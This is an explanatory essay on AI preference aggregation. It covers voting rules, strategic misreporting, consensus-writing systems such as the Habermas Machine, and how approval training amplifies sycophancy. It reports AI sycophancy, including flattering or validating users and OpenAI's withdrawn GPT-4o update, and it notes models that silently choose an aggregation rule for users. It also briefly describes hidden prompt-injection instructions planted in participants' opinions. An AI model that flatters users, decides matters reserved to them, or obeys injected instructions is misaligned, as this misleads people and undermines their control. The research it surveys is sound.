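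In the street example, the same property can hurt the minority. Suppose a planner adds a second version of the pedestrian street with different benches. Two of the five plans are now pedestrian streets, and the residents and shopkeepers prefer both to the shared street, so together they can block it. The commuters can still veto only one plan, so a pedestrian street remains. In general, the commuters can keep the pedestrian street out of the core while versions of it make up less than a third of the list. Once they make up more than a third, the other two groups can block everything else.

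Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters have to find the distribution broadly acceptable. They suggest drawing a voter at random and having a model write from that person's perspective. But if each group on the street drafted its favorite plan, two of the three drafts would be pedestrian streets, and the commuters would lose their veto. They also suggest weighting each option by its average utility, after scaling every voter's utilities to the same total. Plan 1 then has a weight of 27%, so the commuters can still block it, and plan 2 remains the only plan in the core. But this method requires utilities, and scaling them to the same total is a way of comparing utilities between people.

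### When groups overstate their bars

So far the groups have reported their preferences honestly. Suppose the shopkeepers claim a bar of 66 when their true bar is 50. Plan 2 is worth 60 to them, so it now appears unacceptable. A lottery that picks plan 1 with a probability between 53% and 57%, and plan 3 otherwise, still meets every stated bar and is worth at least 66 to the shopkeepers.

This would mislead an adviser that uses Choo and colleagues' search with plan 2 first on its list. The adviser would stop at plan 2 if it were told the truth. If it were falsely told that the shopkeepers need 66 points, it would end with a 46% chance of plan 1, a 23% chance of plan 2 and a 31% chance of plan 3. The shopkeepers would then get 66 points instead of 60, and the commuters would get 50 instead of 55.

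The shopkeepers can exaggerate only so far. If they claim 70, no plan or lottery meets every bar, because the most they can get without pushing the commuters below 50 is about 67. If the town doesn't allow lotteries, any claim above 60 leaves no acceptable plan. Two moderate exaggerations can also make agreement impossible when neither would alone. If the shopkeepers claim 66 and the commuters claim 54, no lottery satisfies both, although plan 2 exceeds everyone's true bar.

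Nash bargaining also rewards people for overstating their bar. Under plan 1 with payments, commuters who claimed a bar of 80 would receive 80 points plus a third of the remaining 10, or 83.3, compared with 63.3 if they told the truth.

Rankings are open to manipulation too. Under the Borda rule, the residents could break the tie between plans 1 and 2 by falsely ranking the shared street last. The shared street would drop to 4 points, and plan 1 would win with 6. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a rule without randomness can select any of three or more options and doesn't simply follow one person, someone will sometimes gain by misreporting a ranking.

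### Removing the gain from exaggeration

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a better result by misreporting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies such rules for AI systems that make many decisions affecting several people. It adapts the classical result that a rule is strategyproof exactly when each person in effect chooses from a menu determined only by the other people's reports, and always gets their favorite item on it. The search through the street plans fails this test because the shopkeepers get plan 2 if they report honestly, but could get a lottery they like better by changing their claim.

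An AI system can pass the test by ignoring how strongly people feel. If it faces many separate choices between two actions, people can vote on each one, and the system counts only which side they take. Exaggeration then achieves nothing, but a commuter who would be ruined counts the same as one who would be mildly annoyed. In a vote between the pedestrian street and the current one, the commuters would lose two to one.

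Another strategyproof rule is random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and does what is best for that person. In the street example, this gives plan 1 a 2/3 chance and plan 3 a 1/3 chance. No group has a reason to lie, but the commuters can expect only 43.3 points, which is below their bar, so the rule doesn't achieve unanimous acceptance.

When people are choosing a single number, taking the median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose the residents want seven car-free days a week, the shopkeepers five and the commuters none. The median is five, and the commuters can't lower it by demanding even more traffic. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a related, approximately strategyproof method for preference training, which estimates each labeler's preferences separately and then takes a median. Wojtowicz and colleagues' own results assume that each person's utility is a weighted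 sum of known features, and that the adviser has already worked out the weights from people's reports.

*Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for recommendation systems in which a separate AI agent represents each stakeholder and a voting rule combines the agents' lists. The agents can't see one another's preferences, because visibility can affect strategic behavior. This secrecy would make the shopkeepers' bluff riskier, since they could no longer calculate that 66 is safe and 70 is not. They would still have a reason to bluff, and a wrong guess could leave the town without any acceptable plan. Forster and colleagues have not yet tested the design.

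### The voting rule inside preference training

Developers who train a model on human comparisons also combine many people's judgments, even if they never choose a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys proven results from social choice theory about this step.

They start with the standard reward model, which predicts preferences from the difference between two answers' scores. If the model has unlimited data and can assign any score to any answer, it ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Trained on comparisons of the street plans, it would give plans 1 and 2 equal scores.

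Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's answer, which looks like routine data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues show that this step turns the rule into Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head majority contests each option wins. Plan 1 wins all three of its contests, so it is now recommended as the sole winner instead of tying for first, even though the commuters would reject it.

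Near-duplicates can also change which plan wins here. If the training set includes a second version of new paving that everyone likes slightly less than the first, the shared street wins by 9 Borda points to 8. If it instead includes a second, slightly worse pedestrian street, plan 1 wins by 9 to 7. This could easily happen in practice, because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but the developer then has to decide which answers count as similar.

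A real reward model can't score each answer independently, because the same parameters have to fit all the answers. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the trained model may rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. This can happen because the weights that best fit the other comparisons may put this pair in the wrong order. A reward model could therefore rank new paving above the shared street, a mistake that none of the standard voting rules would make.

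Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that a person chooses the better of two answers depends on the difference in utility multiplied by a factor η. The higher η is, the more reliably people choose the answer they prefer. In the worst case, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the Borda winner's average utility grows at least linearly with η and at most quadratically. No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a ratio below about η/2.

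A rule called maximal lotteries provides that guarantee. It picks a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats on average in majority comparisons, and developers can approximate it with a method called Nash learning from human feedback. The rule avoids breaking majority cycles arbitrarily, but it gives the commuters no better result. When a Condorcet winner exists, the rule selects it for certain, so it again chooses plan 1 for the street.

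Welfare functions that favor equality need more information. If half the people strongly prefer answer A and half strongly prefer B, the comparisons split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared. With only one comparison per person, we can't distinguish these populations or know whether an egalitarian should be concerned. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions. Nash bargaining would also require knowing the minimum each person would accept.

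### Who picks the rule

The choice of training method can thus settle a dispute between stakeholders without anyone discussing it. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that each method for making AI predictions fair to different groups amounts to a particular bargaining solution among those groups, whether or not its designers see it that way. A small number of decision-makers currently make most of the important design choices in AI development, according to Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*.

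A model can also choose the rule during a conversation. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested this with three language models. Each task gave a model two people's ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. Du used 1,000 sets of invented ratings and 1,000 sets of real film ratings. In 600 of each, the option with the highest sum differed from the one with the highest minimum, as with plans 1 and 2 for the street. Depending on the version, the request left open who should decide how to combine the ratings, kept that decision for the users, or gave it to the model. The table covers the 1,200 cases in which the two options differed.

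| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended one option, decision left open | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Recommended one option, decision kept by users | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Recommended one option, decision handed to model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Picked the highest sum when handed the decision, invented ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Picked the highest sum when handed the decision, film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

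The second row mostly shows that the models follow instructions, since the users had told them to ask before deciding. When the models did not recommend an option, they almost always explained which option each approach would favor and asked which approach the users wanted. They still recommended an option in 83% to 100% of cases where both people had the same favorite. The first row is more worrying because the models nearly always chose an approach themselves unless someone raised the question of which to use.

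Repeating an identical request also changed the recommended option in 8% of cases for GPT, 20% for Claude and 10% for Qwen. All three models applied both rules correctly in all 1,500 direct tests, so an inability to calculate can't explain this. Du's tasks involved only two people and explicit numbers, so they don't show how the models would handle a long discussion among many residents. But a council that asks "Which plan is best for everyone?" could easily get the pedestrian street from one model and the shared street from another.

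*Bargaining Over Bias* (ICML 2026) notes that designers almost always set an AI system's fairness requirements on their own, and studies how stakeholders might negotiate them instead. It proposes a contract with three negotiable numbers: how large a disparity between groups to allow, how much weight to give to harm, and how much accuracy to give up. In simulations with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds, requiring unanimity never produced an agreement. Nash bargaining reached an average welfare score of 2.54. A hybrid that first used medians to narrow the range and then applied Nash bargaining scored 4.06 and reached agreement in every round.

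That comparison somewhat favors the hybrid, because the score adds up the stakeholders' satisfaction, while Nash bargaining maximizes a product of gains. The score also leaves out what happens to the people the system later judges. An advantage of the median stage is that outsiders can check it. The Nash stage could still reward stakeholders for overstating the minimum they would accept.

Bachmann and colleagues argue that people should decide democratically how much weight each stakeholder group gets, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. But the council also needs a voting rule, and any rule for choosing one would itself have to be chosen first. Choosing the voting rule before any plans exist can reduce this problem. At that point the residents don't know whether they will be in the majority or among those who need a veto, so all three groups have reason to look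 for a rule they could accept either way. Once the four plans are public, everyone can work out that choosing the highest sum means choosing the pedestrian street.

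## Training a model to predict what a group will endorse

The voting rules in the previous section start from rankings or ratings that people have given, but a language model can write far more statements than anyone has time to judge. Researchers at Google DeepMind have therefore trained models to predict how each member of a group would judge a text, so a system can compare many drafts and show people only the most promising. Among the training methods in use, this one comes closest to making acceptance the goal.

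### Predicting each person's agreement

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tried to generate statements that small groups with mixed opinions would endorse. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK and asked groups of four or five about political questions, such as whether to lower the speed limit. Each person wrote a short opinion, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, drafted statements from these opinions. The group members then rated each statement's quality and how much they agreed with it, both on seven-point scales.

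The researchers used the quality ratings to fine-tune Chinchilla on the best-written statements. They ignored agreement at this stage because they wanted drafts with a range of positions. They used the agreement ratings to train a reward model, which takes the question, one person's opinion and a draft, and scores how likely that person is to agree. Unlike the reward models described earlier, which give each answer a single score for everybody, this one scores the same draft differently for each member of the group.

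To produce a statement, the system writes 16 drafts, predicts every member's agreement with each, and combines the predictions using a welfare function from the alpha-fairness family described in the first section. The main version sets α to 0, so it returns the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

Groups preferred the system's statements to those of Chinchilla without the extra training in more than 70% of comparisons. Groups were initially divided on about half of the questions. In 41% of those cases, every member rated a statement from the system "somewhat agree" or higher.

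A system like this could succeed by writing pleasant statements that almost anyone would sign. To check for this, the researchers sometimes withheld one or two members' opinions from the model without telling those members. They agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less than the others did on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. So the statements depended on what people had written. The gap is small, perhaps because the people left out often shared a view with someone whose opinion the model received.

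The choice of α decides between the pedestrian street and the shared street, but in this study, switching welfare functions did not measurably change the average rating or the lowest rating in a group. One likely reason is that 16 drafts based on the same opinions differ much less than four street plans do. A draft can also accommodate each person with an added sentence, whereas a street has limited width.

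### The Habermas Machine

The team's next system adds real votes and a round of criticism. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The participants, usually in groups of five, never talk to one another:

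1. Each person privately writes an opinion.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla writes 16 candidate statements based on all the opinions.
3. A smaller reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. The Schulze voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
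6. Each person privately criticizes the selected statement.
7. The system writes revised statements that take the criticisms into account, and the participants rank those too.

People therefore vote only on statements that have already won a simulated election.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in experiments with 5,734 participants in total. In each of 75 groups, one member wrote a statement for the others and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred it. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, and this test had no criticism round. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative,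 but saw no clear difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

After the criticism round, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time. They might have liked it better because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another test in which everyone wrote criticisms but only some of the new statements took them into account. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that did.

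People's own opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions, but it seemed to rise in rounds that a human mediator won, so the effect may come from having a mediator of any kind.

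To find out whether the machine simply sided with the majority, Tessler and colleagues used a text-analysis model to place every opinion and statement on a scale from "no" to "yes", then estimated how strongly the minority's opinions influenced the statements. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Even so, opinions moved toward the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%. These figures are only averages, which is why Chooi and colleagues wanted a veto core instead of the Schulze rule.

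Finally, the researchers ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Agreement within groups rose again, and the researchers found some evidence that opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But the assembly heard no experts and the machine does not check facts, so the new opinions weren't necessarily better informed.

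### A score built from predicted acceptance

Both systems are meant to produce statements that people accept, but they do so by maximizing a score, so they combine acceptability with optimality. They use predicted agreement in place of utility, and a welfare function or voting rule then picks the best draft. Neither system sets a minimum level of agreement that a draft must reach. Bakker and colleagues used "somewhat agree" as a threshold, but only to count successes afterward.

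Even if a reward model predicted each group's values for the four plans perfectly, a system that maximized the average or used the Schulze rule would recommend the pedestrian street, which the commuters would reject. The system could instead discard every draft that someone is likely to reject and pick the highest-scoring draft that remains. However, Bakker and colleagues converted the agreement ratings into comparisons between pairs of statements before training, and comparisons don't show how high a statement must score for someone to accept it. To predict acceptance, the model would have to learn from the ratings themselves.

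In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) defend the move from welfare functions to a voting rule with the familiar arguments that a voting rule avoids comparing how strongly different people feel and may give them less reason to exaggerate.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that when the developers tested the Habermas Machine with parts removed, the simulated election that chooses among drafts contributed most to endorsement. In Bakker and colleagues' statistical model from 2022, by contrast, fine-tuning on well-written statements raised agreement about three times as much as picking the best of 16 drafts did. How much selection adds probably depends on how good the drafts already are and how accurately the reward model predicts people's preferences.

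Those predictions also have to be equally accurate for everyone. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a reward model may wrongly predict the rankings of people who write in nonstandard English or have trouble putting their views into words. The simulated election would then count votes those people would not have cast. The developers suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct any mistakes.

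### Training an agent to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to win votes for a rule that determined how much money people took home, which gave voters a financial stake that people endorsing a statement don't have.

Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One always gets 10, and the other three each get the same amount, which is 10 or fewer depending on the game. Players choose how many coins to put into a shared fund and keep the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among them. After playing under two different rules, the players vote on which one to use again.

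The researchers compared the AI's rule with three others. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the share of their coins that they contributed. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows:

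| Rule | Rich player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

All three rules have drawbacks. Equal division also pays people who contribute nothing, and contributions fell from round to round. The libertarian rule encourages everyone to contribute but preserves the inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in this example loses half of what they put in, and rich players tended to hold back contributions.

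Training the AI on live games would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had contributed and voted. An AI agent then learned which rule won the most votes from these virtual players. The researchers tested that rule on new people, added the results to their data and repeated the process.

| Alternative | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
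| Strict egalitarian rule | 66.2% |
| Libertarian rule | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |
| Human referees, who earned £2 per vote | 62.4% |

The AI's rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. It had no advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal games.

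The rule trained on self-interested virtual players shows why realistic predictions matter. It favored the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. The rich player then stopped contributing, which left the poorer players worse off too. The agent trained on imitations of real people avoided this mistake.

Winning a majority is still much easier than getting everyone to agree. In the games with unequal endowments, about three quarters of the poorer players preferred the AI's rule to the libertarian one, but only about a fifth of the rich players did. If the libertarian rule had been the status quo and every player had had a veto, the AI's rule would have failed in most of these groups. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could let a majority override a minority, but they consider this less of a problem here because the disadvantaged players were the majority. They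 suggest that developers could build protection for minorities into the objective.

### Vague wording wins approval

Critics of consensus-writing systems worry that the easiest way to win endorsement is to say very little. Suppose the town asks for a joint statement about its main street. The model might predict that the three groups would each rate their agreement with "Build the shared street with a bus lane" at 5 out of 7. For "The street should be safe, lively and easy to travel through", it might predict 7, 7 and 6. The second statement has a higher average and a higher minimum, and it would win under any sensible voting rule, but the town still wouldn't know which plan to build.

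An example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random from their divisive questions shows a milder form of the problem. Asked about speed limits, one person wanted lower limits in some built-up areas, another wanted lower limits in general, and a third thought the limits were mostly fine. The system wrote that current limits were appropriate, then called for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel use and pollution. The statement repeats concerns that the first two people raised but rejects the lower limits they both wanted.

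Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who developed the model, expect the problem to get worse in large groups, where maximizing endorsement could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The model's statements were informative in groups of five, but each specific proposal risks losing someone's endorsement, and that risk grows with the size of the group.

Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers, with a bonus for those who won the most support. A language model estimated that support by predicting how 90 interviewees would react. Some students could listen to recordings of the interviewees explaining their views, while others saw only the level of support. Both groups reached about 70% to 75% predicted support, but the students without the recordings wrote policies that were less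 likely to acknowledge opposing views and scored somewhat lower for overall quality. One of these students described adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself". The study is small, but the students faced much the same incentive as a model trained on predicted endorsement.

Later systems provide some evidence of how much support a proposal loses by being specific. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents write opinions, draft statements and vote on behalf of their users. The researchers compared ten ways of producing a joint statement from ten of the site's discussions. Two language models judged whether each statement represented the agents' views better than a simple baseline did, and how close it came to a policy someone could carry out. The table compares the site's own method with a single model instructed to be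 specific.

| | Site's method | Single model told to be specific |
|---|---|---|
| Represents views better than baseline, GPT judge | 62% | 26% |
| Represents views better than baseline, Claude judge | 93% | 87% |
| Ready to carry out (1–5), GPT judge | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Ready to carry out (1–5), Claude judge | 1.5 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a designer has to trade how representative a statement is against how ready it is to carry out, but the two judges' ratings differ sharply on the size of that trade-off. The Claude judge rated the specific statement almost twice as ready to carry out and only slightly less representative. No people rated the statements, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate.

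*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) traces some of the vagueness to how a system searches for words. Its method builds a statement piece by piece and tries to maximize the agreement of the least satisfied person. If the system looks only one word ahead, it may choose noncommittal words because no committed word suits everyone. If it looks several words ahead, it can find a claim qualified enough to be acceptable, such as closing the street to all traffic except buses.

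On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, Blair and Larson's best method did much better than the Habermas Machine for the least satisfied person. But they measured satisfaction by how likely a language model would be to write the statement when writing as someone with that person's opinion. The method searches for statements that score well on this measure, which matched real people's ratings only loosely. The Habermas Machine's statements also came from a different model, which may have lowered their scores. A test with human raters would be much more convincing.

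A town can avoid much of this problem by requiring every draft to name one of the four plans. The system could still choose the reasons and conditions to go with it, but it couldn't win by leaving the decision out.

### Whether agreement is the purpose

Some critics object to the goal itself. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that deliberation should explore conflicts as well as common ground. He doubts that people who sit apart and write to a machine are deliberating at all, and he points out that Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another more. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reviews similar criticisms, including Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organized around reaching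 consensus.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply that people can accept a statement as common ground for discussion without believing it, and that a statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They describe the output as a proposal for people to revise or reject. They acknowledge that private, written exchanges may build less trust and empathy than meeting in person, and that this could make people less willing to carry out what they agreed.

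This answers part of the objection, but it also weakens the claim that endorsement shows acceptance. Commuters might endorse "Most of us want to close the street, but commuters need a fast route" as a fair summary and still vote against closing it. To find out whether commuters will accept the pedestrian street, the town has to ask them about it directly. The training also rewards a statement for recording a disagreement only if people endorse it for doing so.

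### Approval for a machine that seems neutral

People might also endorse a statement because they trust its source. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue in a letter to *Science* that trust in the Habermas Machine may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method, and they call for research on how such perceptions affect the outcome. Sætra adds that people who regard a machine as neutral may examine its statements less critically.

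Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. Outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely than a human mediator's to express the writer's own opinion. The raters may have judged the text accurately, so their ratings don't show that participants approved of the statements because they saw the machine as neutral. Sætra suggests checking whether people judge identical statements differently depending on whether they think a person or a machine wrote them.

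The Democratic AI experiment is some evidence that AI can win approval without this advantage. Its players did not know whether a human referee or the AI was dividing the fund, and most voted for the AI's rule. But they were choosing between payouts they had experienced, which are easier to judge than a paragraph about immigration.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues also worry about the opposite bias, where some people distrust algorithms even when they work well. They recommend explaining how the system works and comparing it with human mediators. An explanation would also help with misplaced trust, provided it covers design choices such as the voting rule.

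### Tracing a statement back to people

Members of a group of five can compare a statement with what they wrote, but in a group of a thousand, nobody can easily tell whose views shaped a sentence or whether the model invented an opinion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose dividing the thousand into 100 tables of ten. Each table would agree on a statement, groups of ten tables would combine theirs, and a final round would combine the ten resulting statements. People could check the statement at every level.

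Small tables make checking easier, but they can hide a minority. If one person at each table objects to the pedestrian street, a hundred people object in total, but each is the only objector at a table of ten in the first stage. If every table's statement leaves out the objection, it will never reach the later rounds. To prevent this, the tables would need to report disagreements as well as common ground.

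Zaghouani proposes tracing each clause to the contributions behind it. The system would look for contributions similar in meaning to the clause, then remove them one at a time, rewriting the clause without each to see what changed. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, and people with less common views could make more challenges. Zaghouani presents this as a design for others to test, so it is not yet known whether the method would identify sources reliably.

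People may also not use their right to make corrections. Users of Habermolt can edit anything their agents write, but only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site had revised an opinion. The agents did not always capture individual views well. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Opinions were more varied when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic, which suggests that asking people at the start works better than relying on them to fix mistakes later.

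### Opinions written to manipulate the result

The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they really think. A shopkeeper could falsely claim to oppose any bus lane to make the group statement less favorable to one. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that participants might learn to manipulate the system after using it repeatedly, and call for tests of how well such tactics work.

Someone could also hide instructions to the model inside an opinion. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes training a consensus-writing model to resist these attacks. Training rewards the model when the statement it writes under attack stays close in meaning to one written without the attack. This reward also accounts for how closely the statement resembles an average of 3,000 others, so generic text should receive a lower reward. Another reward requires the statement to match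 the majority's position.

That last requirement makes it harder for one attacker to reverse the group's view, but it also builds majority rule into the training. In the street example, a model trained this way would side with the residents and shopkeepers against the commuters. The training also does little to counter ordinary exaggeration, because a shopkeeper who overstates an objection to the bus lane writes much the same thing as one who objects that strongly.

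## How rewarding approval leads to sycophancy

A system that learns to win approval can earn higher ratings by finding a plan that suits people better or by making people think better of the plan it already has. Making a poor plan sound good is a form of sycophancy. Researchers have worked out when training on approval makes sycophancy worse, though newer evidence suggests that much of the sycophancy is present before that training starts.

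### When training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies questions in which the user has revealed a false belief. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, and let r be the reward model's score for the answer. The strength of training, β, is high when RLHF's penalty for changing the model's behavior is weak.

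At its ideal end point, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The share of answers that agree with the false belief therefore changes by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

E is the average and Cov is the covariance, both over the answers the model gave before this training. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have a larger e^(βr) than correcting ones. So sycophancy increases when agreement is more common among the model's high-scoring answers than among its answers in general.

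For weak training, the change is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is the share of answers that agreed at the start. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the model almost always corrects the user, so a model that is sure of its facts has little sycophancy to amplify.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreement earns one extra point of reward. At β = 1, training multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by e, about 2.72, relative to one that corrects the belief. The share of agreeing answers rises to (0.3 × 2.72) / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7), or 54%. At β = 2, the share rises to 76%.

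Best-of-N sampling can produce the same result without further training. If the reward model picks from four answers, the user sees agreement unless all four are corrections. The chance of four corrections is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the user again sees agreement 76% of the time. Because only the ranking of the answers matters, a bonus of a tenth of a point for agreement would have the same effect as a full point if the answers otherwise scored equally.

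Strong training can favor agreement even when corrections score higher on average. If a few agreeing answers score extremely well, e^(βr) becomes large enough for those answers to outweigh the difference in averages.

### How raters' bias enters the reward

A one-point lead for agreement means raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time under the standard formula for reward models. A milder bias can have the same effect if training is stronger. The model in the example would still reach 76% agreement at β = 10 if raters chose the agreeing answer only 55% of the time.

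However, agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still earn a lower average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when the standard formula describes the raters correctly, the average reward gap has the same sign as the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction. A few lopsided losses can therefore outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but agreeing answers earn a slightly lower average reward.

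Raters might favor agreement because it sounds supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they have not tested this. They also point out that including people from both sides of a dispute doesn't necessarily cancel the bias. Raters who want the road closed and raters who want it open may each reward answers that favor their own side. A reward model trained on both groups' ratings can learn to give higher scores to answers that agree with whoever is asking.

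One experiment tested how often three public reward models favor agreement with the user. It used factual questions with a user's wrong guess or an objection such as "Are you sure?" added. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct the user, and the reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Style may explain part of this result, since answers written to support the user could also sound warmer or more confident.

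The gap predicted how selection would affect a separate model. On questions where agreement scored higher, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made the model more sycophantic, and on the other questions it made the model less so. An RLHF-trained version of that model was also more sycophantic overall than the version it started from. So RLHF pushes answers toward sycophancy on a large minority of the questions where users are wrong.

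### From early findings to a withdrawn update

Much of the research on this problem goes back to Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023). The paper found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

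In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, because it had become too flattering and agreeable. In the account Shapira and colleagues cite, OpenAI blamed training that put too much weight on short-term signals of user preference. One company's explanation of one update is limited evidence, but it matches the mechanism in the formula.

Many users describe a quarrel or a plan and ask what to do, without stating a belief that a researcher can check. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how much models protect a user's self-image. It compared 11 language models' answers to 3,027 requests for advice with people's answers to the same requests.

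| Behavior | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

People who answer strangers online may be too blunt to be the ideal. Another test in the same study avoids this problem by giving a model both sides of the same conflict, each told in the first person. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong. If one person wronged the other, a model shouldn't clear them both, whatever moral standard it applies.

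Agreement is sometimes correct, as when an adviser tells the residents that a pedestrian street would suit them. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, warn that tests often fail to separate sycophancy from ordinary personalization, and that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

### How much comes from approval training

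In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophancy only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. They looked for a bias toward agreement in three collections of human judgments. In one, the answers crowdworkers preferred were more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in that collection, 8.6 in a collection of public votes, and 1.5 in one that sampled people from five countries to study diverse values.

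Much of this preference was for agreement with sound claims. On mistaken moral claims, the public votes favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country collection slightly favored the less agreeable one. So raters differ in how much they reward flattery, and a developer can reduce the bias by changing whom it asks and how.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. The table averages their results over the three families. "Example answers" is the stage where a model learns to imitate good responses, before preference training.

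| Test | Before either stage | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

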